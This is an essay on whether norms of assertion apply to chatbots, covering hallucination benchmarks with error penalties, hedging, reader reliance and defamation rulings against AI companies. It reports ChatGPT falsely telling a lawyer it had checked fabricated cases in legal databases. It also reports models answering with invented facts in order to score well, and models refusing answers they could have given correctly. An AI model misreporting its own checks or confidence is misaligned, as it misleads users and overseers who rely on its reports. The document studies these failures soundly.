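A stranger says that she really needs to deposit a cheque and asks whether the bank is open. If you aren't sure, you should say "I think it's open" rather than "It's open", though you might have said the latter to someone who was merely curious. Mandelkern and Dorst explain this without claiming that higher stakes raise the standard for assertion. On their account, "I think" signals that you don't know, and omitting it is unhelpful when a lot depends on the answer.

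Other philosophers take such cases to show that the standard varies with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists DeRose, Sanford Goldberg and Mikkel Gerken among them. Some propose one norm whose demands depend on the context, and others propose different norms for different contexts. DeRose keeps the knowledge norm but says that how much it takes to "know" something depends on the conversation. Carter and Gordon think some assertions require a different *kind* of standing, such as understanding the subject, which no level of confidence would amount to.

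Turri objects that if the standard changes, the speech act changes too. On this view, "The war started in 1760" is a conjecture in a quiz but an assertion in a history lesson, and assertion always requires knowledge. The two sides may agree about what is acceptable in each setting, but Turri's description points to a practical problem, since speaker and listener can disagree about whether a statement was a conjecture or an assertion.

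Even on the view that assertion is weak, context can raise the standard a speaker must meet. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Mandelkern and Dorst allow that the people in a conversation can set the standard, and this request set it at knowledge. The model gave three different dates, so its answers were improper even on the weak view.

Usually the user doesn't say how confident the model must be, and the model can't tell what depends on its answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. Overstating a lift's capacity is also worse than making a small mistake while helping a student revise.

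### Writing the threshold into a test

A test can remove this uncertainty by stating the penalty for an error. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed adding an instruction to each question to answer only if the model's confidence is greater than some threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. Some exams for people also penalise errors, including the Indian engineering entrance exam JEE and older versions of the American SAT.

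The size of the penalty makes *t* the exact point at which answering starts to pay. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats abstaining when this is positive. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), which simplifies to p > t.

Suppose a model has an answer that is 80% likely to be correct. With t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points, and the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should answer. With t = 0.9, an error loses 9 points, and the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0, so it should decline. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula yields 3, the figure in the 2026 version.) With t = 0, errors lose no points, so any guess, even a birthday picked at random, has a better expected score than admitting ignorance.

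Whether a model should answer plainly depends on its real probability of being correct. If it reports 80% confidence in answers that are right only 60% of the time, at t = 0.75 it loses an average of 0.6 points per answer.

Tests have long penalised errors, but usually without telling the model. Developers then face a dilemma, because a cautious model does well if the hidden penalty is high and badly if there is none. If the test instructions include the penalty, a single model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration.

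The rule covers only part of the trade-off that Mandelkern and Dorst describe. It penalizes errors, but a test with only three grades (correct, wrong and "I don't know") can't give partial credit for a vaguer answer, such as "some time in autumn".

### What benchmarks reward

Most well-known benchmarks haven't adopted such penalties. Kalai and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten benchmarks from leaderboards popular in mid-2025. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even its scale might rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

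Grading of this kind can put the less reliable model first. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and two OpenAI models had these results on it:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average score if an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

GPT-5-mini scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy because it declined to answer more often. When the researchers told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right, 21.8% against 20.2%.

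A few newer measures do penalise errors. Anthropic reported a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6, calculated as correct answers minus wrong ones. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, similarly scores AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company added this test to version 4.0 of its main index when it dropped three older benchmarks.

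Scores on AA-Omniscience run from −100 to 100. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, giving barely more correct answers than wrong ones. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 44 on the company's board, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 43 with 67% of its answers correct, which implies that it got about 24% of the questions wrong and gave no full answer to the other 9%. On the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest score on a separate measure of hallucination, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8%, presumably because it declines so many questions, so a low hallucination rate isn't impressive by itself.

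These tests deduct one point for an error, so guessing improves the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%. That is a low threshold for answering plainly about a settled fact. With a three-point penalty, Fable 5.1 would have scored just below zero, although it might have declined more questions if told about the larger penalty.

Kalai and colleagues tried higher penalties on SimpleQA in February 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Announcing the penalty helped; with a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's average score was 0.18 when the prompt mentioned it and 0.05 when it didn't. All four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points each still scored below zero, the score a program would get by always replying "I don't know". Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that a model can adjust to a threshold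 and still fall well short of meeting it.

The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers differ. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would discourage a developer who cares about leaderboards. When the prompt included a one-point penalty, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

### The price of a stricter threshold

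In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a strict threshold made a model withhold many correct answers when it couldn't separate them well from its errors. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant that the model lost 52% of its correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. If both error rates are shares of all questions, then out of 1,000 questions the model with the lower AUROC would give 360 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, and decline 590. The model with the higher AUROC would give about 540 correct answers.

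The penalty rule can tell us when this sacrifice is worthwhile. These are the total scores for 1,000 questions:

| Cost of an error | Answer everything | Cut errors to 5%, AUROC 0.71 | Cut errors to 5%, AUROC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 750 | 360 | 540 |
| 1 point | 500 | 310 | 490 |
| 3 points | 0 | 210 | 390 |
| 9 points | −1,500 | −90 | 90 |

With the weaker signal, caution helps only if the penalty for an error is at least about twice the reward for a correct answer, while with the stronger signal it helps almost as soon as the penalty exceeds the reward. When an error loses nine points, the model with the weaker signal would do better not to answer at all, because only 88% of the answers it still gives are correct.

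The model's refusals are also misleading. Of the 590 answers it withholds, 390 would have been correct, so each "I don't know" replaces an answer with about a two-in-three chance of being right. By Mandelkern and Dorst's rule, the model often fails to say the strongest thing it believes. Yona and colleagues would prefer that it give those answers with a hedge.

Yona and colleagues tested leading models on a revised version of SimpleQA and found that most answered nearly everything and made many errors, while those that made fewer errors also withheld correct answers. They warn that a developer who announces a drop in hallucinations may only have raised the confidence the model needs before it answers, and they ask for evidence that the model gives more correct answers at the same error rate. Training a model to refuse obscure questions can also make it evasive about familiar ones.

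### What a reader can infer

Announcing a threshold can give a plain answer a fairly precise meaning. If a model is calibrated and answers only when it is more than 90% confident, a reader who knows this can infer that a plain answer has more than a 90% chance of being right. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment didn't meet those conditions. A negative score means that fewer than 90% of the answers given were correct when the penalty is nine points, and fewer than 75% when it is three. A reader who relied on the announced thresholds would have trusted those models too much.

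Readers often never see the announced confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues put it in the prompt, and they note that real users rarely state one. A developer could put one in the system message, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation starts, but users don't normally see those instructions.

Suppose a prompt tells a model to make its best guess, the model answers "15 June", and someone copies the date into an office birthday list. A colleague who reads the list doesn't know that the date was a guess, so she mistakes what Turri would call a conjecture for an assertion. If assertion is weak, she can infer only that whoever supplied the date thought it was right. If the knowledge norm holds, she can assume that they knew it. If the standard depends on context, she will go by what people expect of a birthday list, which is much more than a best guess.

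Giving the model a confidence threshold therefore determines only when it should answer. Readers also need to know the threshold if it is lower than they would expect for that kind of question.

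## Does a fluent plain answer vouch for its content?

People normally assume that an unqualified statement comes from someone who knows, so a colleague who reads an invented date on an office birthday list has no reason to doubt it. If readers take a chatbot's plain answers the same way, those answers can mislead them even if no norm of assertion applies to the chatbot.

### Speaking as someone who knows

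Benton argues that when you make an unqualified statement, you represent yourself as knowing that it is true, just as you represent yourself as wanting the salt when you ask for it, and as having the authority to give an order when you give one. This would explain why "I hope John is in his office, but he isn't there" sounds wrong, although neither half mentions knowledge. We hope for something only while we don't know whether it is so, but by saying "he isn't there", the speaker represents himself as knowing that John is out. A shop assistant would sound just as odd writing, "I don't know whether your parcel has left, but I can tell you that it has."

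Van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse* develops a similar idea into what he calls the positional theory. On this theory, anyone who uses a declarative sentence signals an epistemic position towards its content, which by default is knowledge. If someone asks which plant wilted, answering "The monstera wilted" is enough to signal that the speaker knows. An expression such as "I think" signals a weaker position instead.

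Van Elswyk takes no stand on where the default comes from, but for a language model the source matters. If the signal depends on the speaker's intentions, or on a norm that binds her, then a chatbot with no intentions and no norm to obey doesn't send it, even if its readers think it does. If the signal comes from a convention about declarative sentences, or from their meaning, a chatbot's sentences send it too. One version puts a silent "I know" in every plain sentence, but it is unclear whom the "I" would refer to when a chatbot produces the sentence. Graham mentions that some languages grammatically require speakers to mark how they know what they say. A model writing in such a language would have to choose a marker for each claim, and the accurate one would often be "hearsay".

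Graham is willing to grant that speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert, but denies that this shows they are required to know it. Odd-sounding sentences are evidence about what a speaker conveys, while we need people's judgements about permission to find out what speakers are allowed to say. Benton argues that the knowledge norm best explains why speakers represent themselves as knowing. Graham replies that the meaning of declarative sentences might explain this without any norm.

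If Graham is right, a speaker can follow the norm and still give a false impression. Most people thought Maria was permitted to tell her guest that she owned the watch, even though her inventory was wrong. But she presented herself as knowing something that wasn't true. Similarly, a model that repeats a wrong date from respectable texts might satisfy the justified-belief norm while giving readers the impression that it knows the date. Developers who adopt one of the weaker norms therefore still have to deal with that impression.

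### Knowledge, reliance and guarantees

Vouching for a claim could mean presenting yourself as knowing it, inviting someone to rely on it, or guaranteeing that it is true. Suppose a stranger at a station tells you that the last train leaves at 11:40. She presents herself as knowing this and invites you to rely on it, but she doesn't guarantee it. If the train leaves at 11:20 and you miss it, she may owe you an apology, but she doesn't have to pay for your taxi.

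Each of these can occur without the others. If you overhear the stranger telling a friend about the train, she represents herself as knowing the time but hasn't invited *you* to rely on her. A mountain guide who says "I don't know which path is right, but follow me" invites reliance without claiming to know. A shop that promises a refund for any faulty lamp guarantees every lamp, although nobody there knows whether yours works.

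A chatbot's plain answer is not a guarantee, especially if a notice on the screen warns of mistakes. Whether the answer implies that anyone knows it to be true depends on why plain statements signal knowledge by default. It is harder for a company to deny that it invites users to rely on the answer, because people use these products to get information they can act on.

### A signal that doesn't vary

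If a model gives plain answers regardless of its grounds, a plain answer is no evidence that its grounds are good. A fuel gauge that always reads "full" is useless for the same reason, even if the tank is usually full.

Suppose a colleague and a model each have the right answer to 75 of 100 questions, and for simplicity count every right answer as known. The colleague speaks plainly in 70 of the 75 cases where she is right and in only 5 of the 25 where she is wrong. Otherwise she expresses doubt. The model states all 100 answers plainly. In general, if a source is right with probability *k*, and speaks plainly with probability *a* when right and *b* when wrong, then the chance that a plain answer is right is

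k × a / (k × a + (1 − k) × b).

For the colleague, this is 70/75, or about 93%. For the model, *a* and *b* are equal, so they cancel out and leave 75%, the same as before the reader saw how the answer was phrased. A reader who trusts the model's plain answers as much as her colleague's will be overconfident by about 18 percentage points.

Fluency adds to the problem. Someone who makes up a date often hesitates, but a model can make up a stranger's birthday as smoothly as it states Einstein's. Models do qualify some of their answers, but older models seldom did. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. About 5% of the answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt when the prompt only posed the question, and 16% did when it also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

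The researchers attribute part of this pattern to training on human preferences. They tested an open reward model, which learns from human ratings and scores answers during training. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. The bias was much smaller in the human ratings. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose, and some of the rejected texts may have been worse in other ways.

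Raters also chose plain text slightly more often than text with expressions of certainty. Training of this kind therefore encourages the plain form people normally use for things they know.

### How much readers rely on plain answers

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people react to such answers. They asked 25 participants to imagine playing a trivia game about little-known capitals with an AI agent called Marvin. Participants saw only how Marvin's reply began, for example "I think it's", and then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin about 10% of the time when the reply expressed doubt, but nearly 90% of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it was plain.

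Participants never saw the answers, so the difference must have come from the wording alone, not from how plausible the answers were. But the sample was small and entirely American, and nobody in this part of the experiment lost anything by relying on a wrong answer. The result is better evidence that people treat plain answers like confident ones than of how often they check a chatbot's answers in ordinary life.

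In a second part of the experiment, participants saw whole answers, found out after each round whether Marvin had been right, and lost a point if they had relied on an error. When Marvin's wording was confident only for correct answers and doubtful only for wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident errors among the first 20 questions. This group made the right choice only 86% of the time, even in the rounds where Marvin's wording matched the accuracy of the answer. Seeing confident errors therefore made participants worse at using the wording when it was informative.

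Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in their answers. Readers' confidence matched the models' accuracy less well than the models' own confidence did, and it was worse at separating correct answers from errors. When the researchers chose explanations whose wording fitted the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed for all three models, though readers' confidence generally remained less well calibrated. The models evidently had some information about which answers were likely to be right that their standard explanations didn't convey.

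### Judging the source instead

A reader who can't go by tone might assess a chatbot as she would assess an unfamiliar website. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, considers five ways of doing this and finds problems with each:

| What the reader considers | Why it usually helps | Magnus's worry about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Established sources have earned their reputation. | A chatbot models how people talk, not how the world is. |
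| Style | People who write like experts have often learned something about the subject. | A model can learn the style without the substance. |
| Plausibility | A plausible claim that someone sincerely asserts may be worth believing. | Absurd answers are easy to reject, but a plausible one may be mere conjecture. |
| Answers she can already check | A source's reliability is unlikely to run out exactly where her own knowledge does. | Good answers on one topic are little indication of what comes next. |
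| Agreement between sources | Several different sources support the claim. | Asking the chatbot again, or asking another one, adds little. |

Readers have good reason to treat fluency as a sign of expertise in people, because learning to talk like a physicist usually involves learning some physics. They acquired this habit from human speakers, and they can't tell from a chatbot's well-written paragraph alone that they should drop it.

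Magnus used the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which only a handful of philosophy papers mention by that name, to illustrate the problems with judging plausibility and with checking familiar answers. Asked about the thesis, ChatGPT attributed it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the name alone shows is wrong. If it had invented a plausible Rudner and a plausible Douglas, most readers would have had no way to notice. ChatGPT could also answer well about the better-known argument behind the thesis and then get the thesis itself badly wrong.

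People normally ask "How do you know?" to test whether a speaker is entitled to the knowledge she seems to claim. A chatbot's reply may have the same fault as its original answer. In 2023, a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

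These examples come from chatbots that answered without looking anything up. When a chatbot links to a document, readers can open it and assess it in the usual ways. Magnus is also too pessimistic about asking again. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same birthday three times, it gave three different dates, so anyone who repeated the question would have learned not to trust it. Matching replies would have been weaker evidence that the date was right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

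Magnus says that a chatbot "can make no distinction between conjecture and assertion". That may be true of its wording, but its internal confidence scores partly separate right answers from wrong ones. Magnus claims that readers need a reason they can explain for trusting a chatbot, and a good tone is not such a reason. Magnus doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can never be trusted.

### Do models recognise the signal?

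Language models appear to have learned that people's plain sentences imply something about the speaker. The October 2026 study of Moore's paradox by Zheng and colleagues tested twelve models on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," using 200 different claims. Rewording the second half, or inserting material before it, generally didn't make the models more willing to accept the sentences, so they weren't just rejecting a familiar string of words.

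The models were much more likely to accept such a sentence when Robin, the imaginary speaker, was reading its first half from a worksheet. To check that the classroom setting alone wasn't responsible, the researchers also had Robin say, in the same classroom, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which wasn't on the worksheet. Acceptance of this sentence fell by 4 percentage points with reasoning switched on and rose by 10 without it, while acceptance of the sentence that began with the worksheet's words rose far more in both cases. Most of the models excused a claim only when Robin was reading it aloud.

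The models also made good predictions about what a person would say when she didn't know something. When Robin had no evidence about a claim and no opinion on it, none of them predicted that she would state it plainly. The smallest Qwen model, for example, put 89% of its weight on her saying that she didn't know. A chatbot that followed the same pattern would not state an invented birthday plainly.

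However, the models' reasoning suggests that they weren't working out what a speaker in Robin's position could say. The researchers analysed 1,741 written records of that reasoning. When the models had no information about Robin's situation, they based a rejection on a rule in 70% of the records, either citing Moore's paradox by name or using the principle that sincere assertion implies belief. In the skywalk case, where Robin has evidence that the walkway is safe but doesn't believe it, Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned the rule every time and based its answer on it about half the time. No record contained reasoning from her evidence and belief to what she might assert.

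Such records may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but they fit Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the models can identify such sentences as odd without having learned what asserting something requires of a speaker. A model could therefore identify the oddity and still state its own guesses plainly.

### A notice that covers every answer

Many chatbots display a notice saying that they can make mistakes. Such a notice doesn't seem to cancel the signal that the chatbot knows what it says in each answer. If someone replied to the question about the plants with "I don't know. But the monstera wilted", she would sound contradictory, because she first denies the knowledge that her second sentence signals. "I sometimes make mistakes. The monstera wilted" sounds fine. Everyone makes mistakes sometimes, and it would still be natural to ask her how she knows about the monstera. Similarly,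 authors who admit in a preface that their book contains errors still assert each claim in it.

A general notice therefore rules out a guarantee but leaves the default signal in place. A notice that every answer is only a guess might cancel that signal, by making each answer like the game-show contestant's answer about the Seven Years' War. But people would find that notice hard to take seriously in a product they use for research. In Greussing and colleagues' sunscreen experiment, a milder disclaimer had no significant effect on how credible people found the chatbot's information.

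Even a reader who takes a notice seriously can't tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones if they are all worded the same way. In the example of the 100 questions, an accurate notice would lower her confidence in each answer from 93% to 75%, which would be right on average, but she still wouldn't know which 25 were wrong.

A warning about a particular answer is more useful than a general one. If a chatbot says that it can't open a document and then summarises it, it has denied having the evidence it would need for the summary. This is close to saying "I don't know. But the monstera wilted."

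### What courts have made of the warnings

Both kinds of warning played a part in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. A journalist, Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely said that Mark Walters, who was associated with the group, had been accused of embezzling its money. Walters sued, but in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v OpenAI LLC* (2025), the court gave three grounds. One was that the statement had no defamatory meaning, because a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken it as fact.

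The court also found that OpenAI had not been at fault. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that the court cited the company's "robust and recurrent warnings". The court refused to hold OpenAI liable merely for running a system that can make errors.

But Riehl had much more to go on than a general notice. According to a passage of the order quoted by AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit and had no information about the period in which it was filed. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that he was also a board member of the foundation, found the claim suspicious and established within 90 minutes that it was false. The ruling therefore doesn't show that a general notice would be enough for an ordinary reader without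 such clues.

A Delaware court has since declined to extend that ruling to a new case at an early stage. The activist Robert Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools invented accusations and criminal convictions against him. Google argued that no reasonable person would have relied on the answers, given its warnings. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (July 2026) refused to dismiss the case because the court couldn't yet tell how the warnings were worded or which users had seen them. Adams added that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from the Georgia case, doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

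This is not a finding that Google is liable, and the Georgia case is less different than it looks. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County also let Walters's case continue, in its January 2024 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, and he lost only after both sides had gathered evidence.

Starbuck also says he told Google about its tools' false statements before the ones he is suing over appeared. If he can prove that Google knew of those particular claims, a general disclaimer will be a poor excuse, because Google would have let its tools make statements it already had specific reason to doubt.

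Starbuck alleges that nearly three million users received falsehoods about him, a figure he got from a plain answer by Google's AI. Google objected that he couldn't call the system unreliable and then rely on it. Adams replied that, at this stage, the court couldn't assume that the AI never told the truth. Readers are in much the same position whenever a system that has made serious mistakes gives them a new answer.

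Munich's regional court went further on 28 May 2026, when it ordered Google to stop making false claims about two related publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for one publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, the overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The publishers said Google's AI had mixed them up with unrelated companies.

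The overview linked to its sources, and users could open a box with further information. According to the headnotes published with the judgment, the overviews are nevertheless Google's own content, not mere search results, so Google is directly liable for them. The news report *German ruling declares Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews* says the court rejected the argument that users were responsible for checking. The order is interim, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting it.

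The Georgia court considered what one well-informed reader could reasonably believe, while the Munich court considered whose statement the overview was, so their rulings don't directly contradict each other. The Munich ruling resembles the proxy view, since it makes Google responsible for sentences that no employee wrote. But neither ruling establishes that a company represents itself as *knowing* what its system produces.

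By the time of the Munich judgment, the same search produced a different overview, which included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Unlike a general notice, this warning was about the specific mistake readers were likely to make.

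## What does hedging change about what a machine may say?

A model can attach a warning to a single answer by hedging it with a word or phrase, such as "I think" or "probably," that weakens its commitment to the claim. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) ask what a hedge weakens, how it does so, and whether a hedged assertion is still an assertion.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the bridge in a small town opened. "It opened in 1874, I believe, but I don't know that it did" sounds fine. "It opened in 1874, I believe; in fact, I know it did" sounds odd, because someone who knows has no reason to hedge. Benton and van Elswyk conclude from sentences like these that a plain statement commits the speaker to knowing it is true, and that a hedge weakens this commitment.

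Some hedges, such as "I think" and "I suspect", attribute a weak attitude to the speaker. Others, such as "apparently" and "reportedly", indicate that she has a less reliable kind of evidence. The difference matters for a machine that may have no attitudes. Van Elswyk points out in *Hedged testimony* that "I heard" doesn't imply belief, so a speaker can add "but I don't believe it" without sounding contradictory. A model that says "According to a local history site, it opened in 1874" likewise makes no claim about its own mind.

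Van Elswyk shows that whether a phrase hedges depends on the question being answered. If the user asks "When do *you think* the bridge opened?", then "I think it opened in 1874" is an unhedged answer about the model's opinion, and it commits the model to knowing what that opinion is.

Benton and van Elswyk explain the weakening by linking a speaker's responsibility to the epistemic position she presents herself as having. A speaker who presents herself as knowing the date has to answer for knowing it, but she has less to answer for if she only presents herself as thinking so. They doubt that people who define assertion as a commitment to defend a claim can use this explanation, because that definition doesn't make the speaker's epistemic position essential to asserting. But a defender of the definition could reply that someone who says "probably" commits to defending only the probability.

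If a hedged assertion were still an assertion of the underlying claim, the knowledge norm would give absurd results. Someone who said "It opened in 1874, I guess" would have to *know* that it did, even though she has said she is guessing. Benton and van Elswyk therefore suggest that defenders of the norm class hedged statements as other speech acts, such as conjectures. This may require a very long list of speech acts, with one for every epistemic position a speaker can occupy.

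McKinnon's norm avoids this by requiring only supportive reasons, so it can cover both plain and hedged statements. Benton and van Elswyk object that this leaves unclear what a speaker is hedging against. Goldberg suggested to them that some hedged statements are assertions by courtesy, which listeners accept because the speaker is trying to help. They answer that a speaker who announces that they are breaking a rule still breaks it.

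### One norm for plain and hedged answers

If hedged statements aren't assertions, we need another rule for when they are proper. Van Elswyk proposes a positional norm, on which a speaker should use a declarative sentence only if they occupy the epistemic position it signals. "It opened in 1874" requires knowledge, because a plain sentence signals knowledge by default. "I think it opened in 1874" requires only that the speaker think so, and "It probably opened in 1874" requires that this be probable for the speaker.

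Without hedges, a speaker who didn't know something would have to either mislead people or say nothing. Van Elswyk calls this the silence/deception dilemma, and argues that hedges exist because they let speakers avoid it by warning listeners how risky it is to rely on a claim. The models in the earlier simulations faced the same dilemma because they could only answer plainly or decline.

Van Elswyk counts a phrase as a hedge only if it cancels the signal that the speaker knows. This excludes phrases like "Don't hold me to this, but…", which protect the speaker without cancelling that signal. If hedges only protected speakers, listeners would gain nothing from them and would have reason to suspect deceit.

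On van Elswyk's account, a hedge changes what the listener may believe as well as what the speaker answers for. A listener who relies only on the speaker's word is entitled to a position no stronger than the one the speaker signalled. Suppose a chatbot says that a colleague's birthday is "possibly 15 June", and a user writes "15 June" on the office birthday list. If someone asks how she knows, she has to answer for the stronger claim herself, because the chatbot never claimed to know.

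On this account, hedges are trustworthy because people internalise social norms, criticise those who break them and care about their own reputations. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that nobody can sanction a chatbot, these pressures don't act on it directly. A user could then trust its "probably" only if something else, such as its training, kept the word consistent with its evidence.

The positional norm also leaves a gap, because it forbids speakers to overstate their position but not to understate it. Someone who knows a date also thinks it is correct, so they can say "I think" without breaking the norm. People exploit this to be polite or to avoid awkward challenges, and van Elswyk notes that it is very hard to catch them. The listener then ends up with a weaker belief than the speaker could have justified. Understating can still mislead, because "I think" usually suggests that the speaker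 doesn't know. But a model that put "possibly" before every answer would almost never break the positional norm.

### Does "I believe" claim less than knowledge?

Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle argue in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief* that belief requires less than assertion. Many philosophers hold instead that knowledge is the norm of both, so that we should believe only what we know. If that were right, "I believe it opened in 1874" would commit the speaker to knowing the date, just as "It opened in 1874" does. But adding "I believe" clearly weakens the answer.

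They use the same method against the weaker norms of assertion. "It opened in 1874, or so I reasonably believe" sounds weaker than "It opened in 1874." If a plain assertion required only reasonable belief, the two sentences would commit the speaker to the same thing.

This is a good argument about what plain sentences convey, but, as Graham replied to Benton, a sentence can signal knowledge even if no norm requires the speaker to have it. Anyone who defends a weaker norm with this reply would have to reject the positional norm, which forbids signalling a position one doesn't have.

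Jonathan Adler and Michael Huemer defend the knowledge norm of belief by saying that in a hedge, "believe" means high confidence, not full belief. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle reply that if Anna says "The talk was about population ethics, I believe", we can then report that Anna believes it, with no sign that the word has changed meaning.

In *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity*, Lauffer agrees that "believe" has one meaning but holds that knowledge is the norm of both belief and assertion. He proposes that a plain assertion often requires a particular kind of knowledge. A doctor who has only heard from her assistant that a patient has cancer may know that he does, but she shouldn't tell him so before she has looked at his charts. "I believe" then signals that the speaker lacks the kind of knowledge the situation calls for, though she may still have knowledge of another kind.

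Lauffer also has to explain why it sounds fine to say "I believe A will win" when horse A has a 45% chance of winning and its two rivals have 28% and 27%, so that A will probably lose. Lauffer thinks the belief breaks a norm but is an understandable mistake, because we compare A with each rival separately and forget to add the rivals' chances together. In support, Lauffer points out that "A will probably lose, but I believe A will win" sounds odd.

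On Lauffer's view, a model that is 70% confident the bridge opened in 1874 shouldn't say "I believe it opened in 1874", because it doesn't know that it did. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle would allow it. Ordinary usage supports their view, since "I believe it opened in 1874, but I don't know" sounds like normal caution, whereas on Lauffer's view the speaker would be admitting to an improper belief.

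### "I think", "probably" and "a 70% chance"

A user who reads "I think it opened in 1874" learns that the model favours that date, but not by how much. If the horse race example is a guide, a speaker can properly say this even when her answer is only the most likely of several and is probably false. "I think" also implies that the model has thoughts, which may not be true.

"It probably opened in 1874" means that the date is more likely right than wrong. To assert it, a speaker needs no attitude stronger than the evidence supports. Van Elswyk observes that "How do you know?" is the wrong challenge to such a statement, and that "Why is that probable?" is a better one.

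"There is a 70% chance that the bridge opened in 1874" makes a claim about a probability, and that claim can be wrong even if the date is right. If the model found the date on a local history site, it has a reason to say 1874, but no reason to say 70% rather than 55% or 90%. To justify the number, it needs evidence about how often such sites are right. If they are right only 40% of the time and the model has nothing else to go on, 70% is much too high, even if the bridge did open in 1874. A user can therefore ask how the model knows the chance is 70%, and the model needs an answer.

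### What it takes to know a probability

A knowledge norm can govern such claims only if it is possible to know a probability. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that it is. On her view, to believe that it will probably rain is to be fairly confident of rain, not to believe something about frequencies or a body of evidence. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* explains that she gives "the probability that P is .6" a single complex content, rather than dividing it into P and an attached degree of belief.

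Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, explains that confidence of this kind must be true and formed in the right way, not by a lucky guess, to amount to knowledge. Here, to say it is true that it will probably rain is just to say that it will probably rain. Easwaran (2018), in a review of the book also titled *Probabilistic Knowledge*, gives an example of why such knowledge matters. You can know that a restaurant is probably to the left without knowing that it *is* to the left, and knowing that it probably is can be enough to make it irrational to turn right.

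Knowing a probability takes more than justified confidence. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, retells Moss's case of a rodeo where 60% of the audience climbed the fence to avoid paying. This figure justifies 60% confidence that Elwood, an arbitrary member of the audience, climbed it. But Moss denies that we *know* he is 60% likely to have done so, because we can't rule out that he is an exception. By contrast, she allows that we can gain knowledge about a bird's colour from the fact that 90% of birds with its call are yellow. She explains the difference by saying that we have a moral or legal duty to consider that a person may differ from their group. Since we have no such duty to a bridge, statistics about local history sites may be enough for a model to know that a date of 1874 for a bridge is 70% likely.

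Suppose the model said there was a 70% chance that the bridge opened in 1874, but it really opened in 1877. If the model was describing its evidence, the real date doesn't refute its claim, because 1874 can still have been 70% likely on the sources it had. But Moss holds that "probably p" is false whenever p is false. On her view, anyone who learns the real date must call the model's claim false, although the model may have been justified in making it.

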